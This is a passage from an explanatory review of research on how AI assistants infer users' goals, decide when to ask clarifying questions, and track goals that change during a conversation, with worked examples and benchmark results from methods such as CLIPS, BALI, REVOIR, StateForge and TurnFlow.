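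| | Cost if the goal is blue (probability 0.6) | Cost if the goal is green (probability 0.4) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Door 2 | 8 | 30 | 16.8 |
| Open Door 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Door 3 is slightly slower for the blue gem but much safer overall. With these figures, the robot should open Door 2 only if it is more than 91% sure that the person wants the blue gem. CLIPS opened Door 3 in the real test case.

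Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the expected-cost rule with an assistant that picks one goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and follows the best plan for it. That assistant opened the unsafe door 66% of the time, and its plans in the maze were 9% longer on average. The random assistant did better in one problem, where the person acted inefficiently and CLIPS inferred the wrong goal. The expected-cost rule chose the wrong action with high confidence, while the random choice was sometimes right.

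The rule also places no value on an action's ability to reveal the goal, because each C(a, g) is the cost of continuing as if both partners will know the goal from the next turn. Even if a CLIPS assistant could speak, the rule would therefore assign no benefit to asking a question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest planning for such questions as a next step.

### Why the assistant's own actions are not evidence

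The formula for the posterior leaves out the assistant's own actions. Including them can badly mislead the assistant, even though the joint plan covers both partners.

Suppose the robot stands still for its first three turns because it is unsure what to do. If the person wanted the green gem, the joint plan would give the robot nothing to do, so it would stand still on, say, 90% of turns. For any other gem, it would stand still on 30% of turns. If the robot treats its own idleness as evidence of the person's goal, each turn triples the odds of the green gem. After three turns, the probability of green rises from 25% to 90%. The robot concludes that the person doesn't need help, which gives it even less reason to move.

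The robot has learned nothing about the person, because the robot decided to stand still. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid the mistake by treating the assistant's actions as *interventions*, a term from the study of causation for changes someone makes to a system from outside. An intervention can have effects, but it isn't evidence about what would normally have caused it. CLIPS therefore leaves out the probability of the assistant's actions when it updates its beliefs.

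The assistant can still learn from how the person responds. If a robot assistant opens the blue door and the person walks away from it, that is evidence that the person doesn't want the gems behind that door.

The same mistake can happen outside mazes. A shopping assistant might guess that a customer wants vanilla, put vanilla essence in the cart, and later treat its presence there as a sign that the customer likes vanilla. The customer's failure to object would be some evidence, but only if the customer had looked at the cart.

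### How much CLIPS helped

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 maze problems and 25 problems in VirtualHome, a simulated household. They also asked 100 people to each judge 15 of the maze problems by choosing which gems the person might want and how the robot should help. The table shows the maze results. Plan length is relative to CLIPS, so 1.26 means 26% more steps.

| | Probability given to the true goal | Share of chosen keys and doors that were right | Relative plan length |
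|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Language only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 |
| Literal assistant, most efficient version | – | 0.65 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – |

Some problems fit several gems equally well, yet CLIPS chose the right keys and doors almost every time.

Words and actions also complemented each other in the household problems. In one problem, the person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request specifies what to fetch, and the number of plates suggests that three of each are needed. CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63 across these problems, compared with 0.37 from language alone and 0.25 from actions alone.

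The figure of 1.68 for actions alone partly reflects how the test worked. The assistants stopped updating their beliefs once the person had spoken, so an assistant that ignored words had to rely on whatever it had inferred by then. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let the assistants keep learning from the person's later moves, the figure for actions alone fell to 1.15. The assistant that used only language stayed at 1.26, since the person said nothing more. In the maze, then, much of an instruction's value comes from letting the assistant start helping sooner.

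The tests also suited CLIPS, because the researchers wrote the problems and the user was a program that planned much as CLIPS assumes users do. The results show what the method can do when its model of the user is nearly right.

The comparison with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that could interpret images, is now mainly of historical interest. It received only the final frame of each animation, while people saw the whole sequence. Its score of 0.29 was close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four gems. Its responses included made-up labels for keys and errors about which gems were behind which doors. One response treated a request for "the red key" as evidence that the person wanted the red gem. Its reasoning about keys and doors was otherwise fairly coherent, so much of its difficulty probably came from misreading the picture. Newer models do better on such puzzles, though Ying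 and colleagues found factual mistakes in OpenAI o3's explanations even when its answers resembled people's.

### Measuring uncertainty and deciding to ask

An assistant that can ask questions needs some way to decide when it is too uncertain to go on. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*:

H = −Σ P(g) × ln P(g)

Entropy is zero when the assistant is certain of one goal. It reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n goals are equally probable. With natural logarithms, the unit is called a *nat*.

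The *expected information gain* of a question is how much the answer should reduce entropy. To calculate it, the assistant works out what its entropy would be after each possible answer and takes the average, weighted by the probability of each answer. It then subtracts this average from its current entropy.

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2025) describes BALI, a system for a robot that helps someone cook. If the person says "I want a quick Italian dinner" and starts boiling water, a language model proposes dishes that fit both and scores each one. The robot plans a few steps ahead and favours actions that suit the plausible dishes and the person's stated preferences.

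BALI asks a question when:

H > interruption cost × ln(number of goals)

The interruption cost jumps to a maximum just after the robot asks something, then falls steadily to a minimum, so the robot doesn't pester the cook. Multiplying by the logarithm means the rule in effect compares the interruption cost with the current entropy divided by the maximum entropy.

Suppose the robot gives fruit oatmeal a probability of 0.7 and gives a parfait, a smoothie and a salad 0.1 each. The entropy is 0.94 nats, which is 0.68 of the maximum, ln 4 (1.39). The robot therefore asks only if the interruption cost is below 0.68. If the four dishes were equally probable, it would ask whenever the cost was below 1.

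Ghose and colleagues describe this rule as weighing information gain against the drawback of interrupting, but the formula uses the robot's total uncertainty instead of information gain. So the rule can make the robot ask even when no available question would distinguish between the dishes.

Once BALI decides to ask a question, it chooses the one with the largest expected information gain. For simplicity, it assumes that all possible answers are equally likely, which can change the choice. In the example, "Do you want it warm?" separates oatmeal from the three cold dishes, while "Do you want yogurt in it?" might separate oatmeal and salad from the parfait and smoothie.

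| Question | Gain with the right answer probabilities | Gain if answers are equally probable |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you want it warm?" | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| "Do you want yogurt in it?" | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The question about warmth is better because its answer has a 70% chance of settling the matter at once, but BALI's shortcut would slightly favour the question about yogurt.

### What BALI's cooking tests found

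Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated cooking sessions. In each one, a program followed one of 30 recipes and gave the robot two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast". The robot didn't know the list of recipes. The researchers counted any step the recipe didn't need as a mistake.

| Method | Mistakes per session | How often the top guess was right |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone, small | 13.1 | 56.4% |
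| Language model alone, large | 11.4 | 45.4% |
| Actions only | 11.8 | 49.8% |
| GOOD | 13.4 | 56.7% |
| BALI, no questions | 4.9 | 57.5% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.1 | 75.2% |
| BALI with questions, large model | 3.1 | 78.9% |

GOOD here is the 2024 version of the dialogue method. It was at a disadvantage because it learns nothing from the cook's actions. BALI asked roughly two questions per session.

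When BALI asked no questions, its top guess was hardly more accurate than GOOD's, but it made fewer than half as many mistakes. Its top three guesses included the right dish 98% of the time, compared with 90% for GOOD. BALI probably made fewer mistakes because it favoured actions that suited several likely dishes, as CLIPS does when it opens the safer door.

Asking questions raised the accuracy of the top guess by about 20 percentage points but prevented only one or two further mistakes. Giving BALI the list of 30 recipes prevented more, and with the list it made 1.9 mistakes even when it couldn't ask anything.

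Ghose and colleagues also report that, with questions, the robot's last wrong guess came only 6% to 7% of the way through a session. This contradicts the accuracy figures, because if the robot were always right after that point, its top guess would be right at least 93% of the time, not 75% to 79%. The claim that BALI settles on the right dish so early is therefore best disregarded.

Unlike real cooks, the simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds. Ghose and colleagues also tried BALI on a real robot arm, but only in three sessions with members of their research group. In one, a participant asked for "something healthy" and fetched vegetables. The robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl, and inferred from the answer that they were making a salad. In another, the robot started blending a smoothie before it had all the ingredients. The robot needed 12 to 14 seconds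 of computation for each step, which is slow for a kitchen.

### Whether the answer would change the action

Entropy measures how uncertain the assistant is about the goal, but not whether that uncertainty affects what it should do next. After the request for the blue door in the gem hunt, the blue and yellow gems each had a probability of 0.465. The entropy was 0.93 nats, nearly the same as in the oatmeal example, so an assistant following BALI's rule would ask in much the same circumstances. But the robot should unlock the blue door for either gem. Asking which gem the person wants would change its next move only about 7% of the time, when the answer was red or green.

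BALI's rule can also skip a question worth asking. Suppose a baker is 95% sure that a customer has no nut allergy. The entropy is only 0.20 nats, so the rule would ask only if the interruption cost were below 0.29. An almond cake is worth 10 to a customer without an allergy and −1,000 to one with an allergy, while a plain cake is worth 8 to anyone. Without asking, the baker should serve the plain cake and get 8. After asking, the baker can serve almond cake 95% of the time and plain cake otherwise, for an average of 9.9. Asking adds 1.9, so the baker should ask unless the interruption cost is higher than that.

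This quantity is the *value of information*. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define it for questions in conversation:

value of a question = average value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the wood probably matters more, even if the assistant is equally unsure about both.

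If an assistant chooses the best action given its beliefs, a question that takes no time or effort never has a negative value, because the assistant can ignore the answer. The value is zero if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the user said.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method for deciding whether to ask the user a clarifying question. For ambiguous factual questions, a language model proposes five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then suggests five clarifying questions. For each one, REVOIR simulates the answer a user would give under each interpretation, updates its estimate of what the user means, and estimates how good its next response would be. It asks the best question only if the expected improvement outweighs the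 effort of reading and answering it.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a version that optimizes for information gain instead. The results below are from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Scores range from 0 to 1. A word budget is the longest message users will tolerate.

| Method | Questions per conversation | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 |
| Ask until entropy is low enough | 3.9 | 0.522 |
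| Information gain, best result | 5.3 | 0.540 |
| REVOIR, small word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, large word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Reason in words, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| Same model, shown the right answer | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR did about as well as the information-gain version while asking about a third as many questions. The differences in score are small, though, and REVOIR's wasn't the best. A method that generates 20 responses by reasoning in words and then chooses among them scored 0.564 with 5.6 questions, but it used more computation.

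The advantage was clearer in ADAPT, a simulated household where a user has hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences after seeing examples of other users. A model trained to ask useful questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about half the preferences, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked an eleventh as many questions.

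### Letting the user correct a guess

Users often tell an assistant when its answer isn't what they meant, so answering based on a guess can serve the same purpose as asking a clarifying question. Most work on clarifying questions instead assumes that the conversation ends when the assistant answers.

Suppose a waiter is 70% sure that a customer wants coffee. Asking takes half a minute of the customer's time, and swapping a wrong drink takes one minute. Bringing coffee without asking wastes 0.3 minutes on average, so the waiter should bring it. If the café is about to close and a wrong drink would be as bad as wasting five minutes, guessing is as bad as wasting 1.5 minutes on average, and the waiter should ask.

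Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this by letting the simulated user correct wrong answers. Only REVOIR then needed fewer questions and corrections in total. At its best it needed 3.6, while the information-gain version needed 6.9 for almost the same score (0.57 and 0.58).

They also found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when set to reason for longer. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to answer its first interpretation of the request. Bila and colleagues saw a similar tendency in their block-building task. Claude Opus 4.5 filled gaps from context in 92.4% of cases even with Literal Lisa, for whom this was usually wrong.

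REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful mainly because it sets up a later one. Its users were also all language models. Human users may give vaguer answers or fail to notice a wrong answer, which would make relying on corrections riskier.

A text assistant can also answer several interpretations at once. A long list of answers may be fine on a screen but tedious to listen to. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to choose between guessing, covering several interpretations and asking, according to penalties stated in advance. The model adapted to the penalties it was given, including values not used in training.

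### Training assistants to ask

Language models often ask questions at the wrong times unless developers train them not to. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) observes that clarifying questions remain rare in practice, despite years of research. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model had to work out which object a user meant. Before training, it asked a question in 51.9% of the episodes that needed none, and asked none in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers, such as to add an item to the cart, that did not help identify the object.

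After training, one version asked questions in every ambiguous episode and in none of the clear ones. Learning when to stop asking was harder. In one run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice episodes. By the end, it answered after one question in 84% of the episodes that needed two or three.

Researchers have tried several kinds of reward. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) bases its training signal on information gain. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses 25,000 artificial conversations and rewards both the timing and the quality of questions. It reports a success rate 80% higher than the untrained model's.

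M R and colleagues take a detailed description of a photograph, hide up to 15 details and rewrite the rest as a short request. A model questions a simulated user that has the full description, then writes its own description of the photograph. Its reward is the share of hidden details it recovers.

When the model asked as many questions as there were hidden details, training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it couldn't ask any, the share was 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so training had improved its questions and not its guesses. When the trained models could decide when to stop asking, they tended to stop too soon and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

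M R and colleagues also tested the model on 76 people in a preregistered study. Participants looked at a picture, described it and answered up to 15 questions, stopping when they liked. An image generator then tried to recreate the picture.

| Average per picture | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
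| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Improvement in similarity to the picture | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People got better pictures in less time. They chose when to stop, so the lower number of questions isn't evidence that the trained model stops asking once it has enough information. M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they felt they had conveyed what mattered. Some may instead have tired of the questions, which were each about 21 words longer.

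The participants could see the target picture throughout, so they could always look up the answer. Someone commissioning a picture from scratch may not know what kind of wood the table should be.

### Learning about a user from past sessions

A user's history can make some questions unnecessary. CLIPS gives every goal the same prior, but a programmer who has for months asked for tests with every new function probably wants them this time too.

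*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a second agent that keeps track of what the programmer wants. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think and want. The second agent stores the full record of past sessions, a summary of each one, and a profile of the programmer's habits and preferences that is updated after each session. When the coding agent is unsure about an instruction, it can ask the second agent, which searches these records and suggests what the programmer probably means.

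To test the system, Zhou and colleagues built 15 profiles from 453 real coding sessions and paired them with 500 software problems, replacing each problem's description with a vague request. A language model played the programmer, and some profiles had it answer only one question or complain if the agent asked too many. With Claude Sonnet 4 writing the code, the system solved 59.7% of the problems, while the coding agent alone solved 18.1%. On an existing test with vague requests but no history, the figures were 63.4% and 51.9%.

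The programs that checked the solutions tested whether the code worked, not whether it suited the programmer's taste. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from learning to get information out of each simulated programmer. This skill is useful, but how much it helps depends on how realistic those programmers are.

When the coding agent had to search the records of past sessions without help, it did worse than the paired system with every model tested. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it did worse than with no records at all, solving 14.4% of problems instead of 18.7%. Zhou and colleagues argue that the history distracts an agent that is also trying to write code.

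Seventeen professional developers then used the system for three weeks. They accepted 74.1% of its 174 suggestions and another 12.1% with changes. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the developers worked faster or whether simpler suggestions would have been as popular. Some of the suggestions were also fairly safe, such as adding tests for a new function.

The system did best when a request was somewhat vague but included technical details. When developers asked for suggestions without context, it tended to offer generic advice. In a sample of 50 suggestions, the successful ones typically had a stated confidence of 90% to 95%, while the failures were often around 70%. An assistant could use a gap like that to decide when to ask the developer instead of relying on the profile.

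## Keeping up when the user's goal changes

Ordinary Bayesian updating treats every message as evidence about the same goal. If a user changes their mind, their earlier messages were accurate when sent but describe a goal the user no longer has.

Suppose a user wants a restaurant in either Manhattan or Brooklyn. The two are equally likely at first, and the user is nine times as likely to name the borough they want as the other one. They mention Manhattan in three messages, change their mind, and mention Brooklyn in a fourth. An assistant that assumes a fixed goal multiplies the likelihoods of all four messages. The first three put the odds at 729 to 1 in favour of Manhattan, and the fourth lowers them only to 81 to 1, so the assistant is still 99% sure of Manhattan. The user would have to mention Brooklyn four times in total before the assistant favoured it.

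The assistant can instead allow the goal to change between messages:

P(gₜ | m₁, …, mₜ) ∝ P(mₜ | gₜ) × Σ P(gₜ | gₜ₋₁) × P(gₜ₋₁ | m₁, …, mₜ₋₁)

Here gₜ is the user's goal when they send message t, and the sum runs over every goal they might have had at the previous message. The new term, P(gₜ | gₜ₋₁), is the probability of moving from one goal to another. If the user has a 10% chance of changing borough between messages, the first mention of Brooklyn lowers the probability of Manhattan to 47%, and a second lowers it to 9%. If the chance is 50%, the assistant ignores everything except the latest message.

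Wording can make a change much clearer. A user who still wants Manhattan would hardly ever say, "Actually, make it Brooklyn." If a user who now wants Brooklyn is 500 times as likely to say it, an assistant that allows a 10% chance of change lowers the probability of Manhattan to below 2%. An assistant that assumes a fixed goal still gives Manhattan a 59% probability.

If the assistant discarded all the earlier messages, it would lose details that may still apply, because a new borough doesn't imply a new day or a different number of guests. It has to work out which parts of the request have changed.

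### Four kinds of change

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) uses a restaurant search to distinguish between revealing a detail, revising one and switching to another task. The table adapts this example and adds withdrawal. In the table, the user has already asked for a restaurant in Manhattan on Friday.

| Change | Next message | What the user now wants |
|---|---|---|
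| Reveal | "One of us is vegan." | A vegan-friendly restaurant in Manhattan on Friday |
| Revise | "Let's do Brooklyn instead." | A vegan-friendly restaurant in Brooklyn on Friday |
| Withdraw | "Our vegan friend can't come, so ignore that." | Any restaurant in Brooklyn on Friday |
| Switch | "Book us a table at the second one." | A reservation in Brooklyn on Friday |

Ordinary updating can handle the first message, because the friend was vegan all along. The second replaces one value with another. The third removes a requirement without replacing it, so the assistant should go back to having no information about diet and shouldn't conclude that the group wants steak. The fourth changes the task, but the user still expects the assistant to remember Brooklyn and Friday.

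A change can also invalidate things the user never said, such as the assistant's shortlist of vegan restaurants once the vegan friend drops out.

Older dialogue systems handled changes in the user's goal through *dialogue state tracking*. A designer lists the slots a request can have, such as area, day and cuisine, and the system fills, overwrites or clears them after each message. Tao, Tao and Wang (2026) note in *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* that this approach wasn't designed for open-ended requests, changing constraints or goals that depend on one another. If the user asks for "somewhere my grandmother can hear us" and the designer didn't include a slot for noise, the system can't record that requirement.

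Real users mix these kinds of change. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 57 models on 256 conversations, each with four tasks and based on patterns in user logs. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, completed all four tasks in 14.5% of conversations. It succeeded on 78% of first tasks and 50% of fourth ones. Many tasks also required the model to coordinate several tools, so these scores reflect more than its ability to follow changes. The models are also now old.

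### Conversations that end at a known problem

Grading a conversation in which the user's goal changes requires knowing what the user wants at the end. Tack and colleagues therefore start with problems that have known answers and work backwards. A language model splits each problem into a task and the details it depends on, then invents earlier stages of the conversation that could have led to it. These stages include wrong values that the user later corrects and earlier tasks that share some of the details.

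Suppose the original problem is to find how much a baker earns in a week by selling 12 loaves a day at $3 each. The user might first ask how many loaves the baker sells in a week at 10 a day, then correct the 10 to 12, ask about earnings instead, and finally give the price. By the last message, the user's request matches the original problem, so the original grader can mark the answer.

Tack and colleagues published results for nine models in July 2026. Each conversation contained up to six changes: two reveals, two revisions and two switches. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models, first with the whole problem in one message and then with the changes.

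| Model | School maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 also fell to zero on software repair, but this doesn't show that they followed outdated requests. Tack and colleagues report that several agents, including GPT 5.1, used up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn. Fewer than 4% of the calls ran or edited code, and the rest searched through files. The researchers doubled the limit for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, which scored 76% and 72%, so the software results aren't directly comparable across all the models.

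Tack and colleagues also tested each kind of change separately. These are the results for GPT 5.5.

| Changes | School maths | Database queries | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 80% | 65% |
| Two reveals | 96.0% | 76% | 46% |
| Two revisions | 97.0% | 77% | 61% |
| Two switches | 87.5% | 65% | 62% |
| All six | 80.5% | 71% | 57% |

Switching tasks lowered scores the most in maths and database queries. In search, scores fell more when the model received the details gradually, perhaps because it started searching before it had enough information. The database and search tests had only 100 questions each, so chance may explain some odd results, such as the database score being higher with all six changes than with task switches alone.

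To see whether the model had misunderstood the user, Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 after each turn of the maths conversations what the user currently wanted. Another model judged its descriptions correct 96% of the time after two revisions, but 82% after two switches. They also tried restating the current request in full at every turn. With two switches, this raised GPT 5.5's database score from 65% to 75%, still below its 80% when the whole problem came in one message.

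The simulated users often introduced changes with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". Real users may give less warning, which would make the changes harder to notice.

### Intent drift

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on *intent drift*, a failure in which parts of a request that the user has replaced or withdrawn still shape the result. A model can also fail in a long conversation for other reasons, such as missing a detail or making an arithmetic mistake.

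Their benchmark, IntentFlux, represents a request as a set of small goals. The user can add, delete or replace goals. A language model plays the user and follows a planned sequence of these changes. The original grader then marks the final answer. Some of the planned goals are *decoys*, which the user states and later withdraws. The researchers keep a decoy only if obeying it would change the grade. In the restaurant example, a withdrawn request for outdoor seating would be useless as a decoy if every suitable restaurant had a terrace.

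The September 2026 results cover eight models on 125 tasks, including coding, maths, database queries and summaries. The table shows the share of tasks on which each of four of these models received full credit.

| Model | One message | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 |
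| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 |

In a larger set of conversations built the same way, the easy ones averaged 1.6 replaced or withdrawn items and the hard ones averaged 4.7. So one or two outdated items were enough to cause a large drop.

The scores in the first column look low partly because 42 of the 125 tasks involve summaries or descriptions of tables, where full credit is almost impossible. Gemini 3.5 Flash never received full credit on them. On the other 83 tasks, it fell from 95% with a single message to 40% in the hard condition.

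Hard conversations were also longer, averaging 37 turns compared with 13 for easy ones. To find out whether length explained the losses, Zhang and colleagues built control conversations with the same number of turns but no changes. In these, the user stated every requirement at the start, then kept confirming that nothing had changed. The average scores below are for Qwen3.5-122B and include partial credit.

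| Conversation | Average score |
|---|---|
| One message | 0.778 |
| Same number of turns, no changes | 0.734 |
| With changes | 0.469 |

The control shows that extra turns alone account for only 0.044 of the total loss of 0.309, so the number of turns isn't the main cause. Outdated information may not have caused all of the rest. In the control, the model received all the requirements in the first message, but in the other conditions it had to collect them from many messages, which may also have caused some of the loss.

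Maths was an exception. On the 21 maths problems, Qwen3.5-122B's score fell from 0.952 to 0.667 in both the control and the changing conversations, so extra turns were enough to explain the whole loss. Length probably doesn't explain all of the maths results of Tack and colleagues, though, because two switches hurt GPT 5.5 much more than two revisions did in conversations of the same length.

Zhang and colleagues also found that when the user deleted a goal, the models often left it out correctly. When the user replaced a value in a task that required calling a software function, a common mistake was to put the new value in the wrong place. This is like hearing "make it eight" and booking a table for eight people instead of for eight o'clock.

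### Rebuilding the list of requirements

One remedy is to work out what the user currently wants before answering. Zhang and colleagues' system, StateForge, uses a language model to update a list of the user's current requirements after each message. If the user withdraws a requirement, the system removes it along with any conclusions that depended on it, such as the shortlist of vegan restaurants. It then places the updated list just before the user's latest message and keeps the rest of the conversation. Finally, it checks that the answer has the right format.

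Zhang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-122B in September 2026. These scores come from a separate comparison on medium-difficulty conversations, so they can't be compared with the 0.469 above.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conversation alone | 0.367 |
| Rolling summary | 0.354 |
| Compressed history | 0.392 |
| StateForge | 0.467 |
| True list of requirements supplied | 0.549 |
| One message | 0.778 |

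Summarising or compressing the conversation made little difference, perhaps because a shorter history can still contain both Manhattan and Brooklyn. StateForge recovered about a quarter of the loss. Giving the model the true list of what the user wanted recovered 44%, so more than half of the loss remained. Misreading the goal is therefore only part of the problem. The model also has to act on the current request while the old ones, and any work based on them, are still in its context.

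*When Context Changes* (2026) shows how old information can interfere. A user who has switched from visual learning to reading mentions visual learning again, explicitly calling it an earlier choice. When that reminder came nearer the question, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, gave the old answer 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%. GPT-4o never gave the old answer in either condition.

If the old conversation is the problem, an assistant could list the current requirements and start again with only that list. If the list were correct, this would be equivalent to receiving the whole request in one message. But the assistant would no longer have the conversation it needed to find a mistake in the list. Showing the user the list first would reduce that risk. In a separate test with live tools, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.697 when the request didn't change, 0.594 after a series of changes, and 0.720 when the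 simulated user followed those changes by restating the full request. It earned full credit on 19% of tasks in all three cases, so the gain from restating the request came from partial credit.

It isn't clear that StateForge's list works better than a simpler reminder. In another run, Zhang and colleagues gave the model a plain recap of the conversation, using as much computation as StateForge. The recap scored 0.441 and StateForge 0.428, a difference too small to show which is better. Keeping the list doesn't require a large model, though. A tracker with 9 billion parameters scored 0.399, not clearly worse than the 122-billion-parameter version.

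Tao and colleagues' method, published in August 2026, also keeps an explicit record, but it separates what the user wants from what the assistant has learned about the world. Ordinary code extracts facts, such as a flight's price or fare type, from the results of tool calls. The language model keeps a second record of the user's goals, any missing information and the conditions an action must meet. It marks each goal as active, pending, completed or blocked.

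The system helps when a new fact makes a plan impossible but the user's goal stays the same. In one example, a customer wants to change a flight and keep a checked bag. The assistant finds that the ticket is basic economy, which the airline doesn't let customers change. The system marks the change as blocked and switches to cancelling and rebooking, while keeping the checked bag as part of the goal.

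In tests where all the users were simulated, the method raised GPT-5.5's success rate on airline tasks from 63.5% to 66.5%, and its score on tasks that combined several services from 22.5 to 29.8 out of 100. The best competing method, which writes summaries based on the user's goals, scored 65.0% and 27.0. A more general summarising method lowered GPT-5.5's success rate on shop orders from 77.5% to 52.0%, probably because its summaries left out details such as order numbers.

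Tao and colleagues also found that the agent overlooked a known fact in 8% of attempts with their method, compared with 14% when it kept the full history. Rule violations hardly changed, which suggests that the models sometimes misunderstood a rule even when they had the relevant facts.

### Noticing that the whole request has changed

An assistant can follow each change to a user's goal and still miss their combined effect. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a beginner who wants an inventory tracker in Excel. The user gradually adds barcode scanning, live updates across several locations, automatic ordering from suppliers and demand forecasts, then asks for a timeline for building it all in a couple of months. By then the spreadsheet has become a large software project, and a reply counts as correct only if it rejects the timeline. In the example, the model recognised how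 complex the project had become but still provided a month-by-month plan.

TurnFlow contains 490 scenarios in five categories, with a simulated user who reacts to the assistant's replies. In *scope creep*, as in the Excel example, a request grows beyond the user's means. In *goal shift*, the user moves on to practical details before settling a bigger decision. For example, someone unsure about moving abroad might start asking about removal firms, then mention a fact that rules out the move. At that point, the assistant should return to the original decision.

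These are some of the November 2026 results.

| Model | All scenarios | Keeping track of stated details | Scope creep | Goal shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 59.6% | 93% | 44.3% | 54.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.8% | 90% | 27.8% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.7% | 96% | 25.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.9% | 93% | 10.1% | 10.5% |

All nine models tracked stated details well but averaged only about 25% on scope creep and goal shift. GPT-5.5 was the best at tracking details and among the worst at goal shift, so better record-keeping alone seems unlikely to solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues gave models a summary of the user's requirements, GPT-5.5 improved by 7.3%, but no such aid raised the overall pass rate by more than 0.6%.

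Many of the failures disappeared when the researchers put all the user's information into a single prompt, so the models could recognise the problem when they saw everything at once. Chen and colleagues suggest that in conversation, a model commits to a plan by accepting one small request after another.

They tested how the conversation affected results by taking scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed. When the second model received the first model's whole conversation up to the final request, 62.5% of its failures became passes. When the first model received the second's conversation, 60.4% of its passes became failures. Giving models their own earlier conversations changed none of the results. Copying only the user's messages still turned 45.8% of failures into passes and 54.2% of passes into failures, so the assistant's replies don't fully explain the effect, although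 they had shaped what the simulated user wrote.

The low scores partly reflect a judgement about how an assistant should behave. Some users would rather get a rough plan with a warning than a refusal. Human reviewers accepted the pass criteria in 89 of the 100 scenarios they checked, which supports the criteria but leaves some room for disagreement.

### Changes the user doesn't state

People may not mention it when a new job or a medical diagnosis changes what they want. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but never says so. An assistant that keeps answering her with questions has recalled her stated preference correctly but failed to update it.

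Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks to find out how often events change preferences. Participants described a new experience they had planned, used a seven-point scale to rate six preferences it might affect, and rated them again about two weeks later. The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the ratings moved by at least three points. Of 470 events, 17.5% met this criterion.

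An assistant that dropped old preferences after every event would therefore usually be wrong. But the figure comes from planned experiences over a couple of weeks, and a serious diagnosis may well have a greater effect. The effect also depends on the preference. A diagnosis of coeliac disease almost certainly changes which restaurants are suitable, while a promotion may not.

Li and colleagues used these findings to generate six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. A life event appears in the conversations, but the message about it doesn't state the new preference. Models then choose among five replies, and when a preference has changed, one reply usually fits the old preference. In the November 2026 version, the best of 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of 4,245 questions correctly. Ten models scored below 20%, the rate expected from guessing.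 Scores can fall below that rate because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered incorrectly without seeing the conversations.

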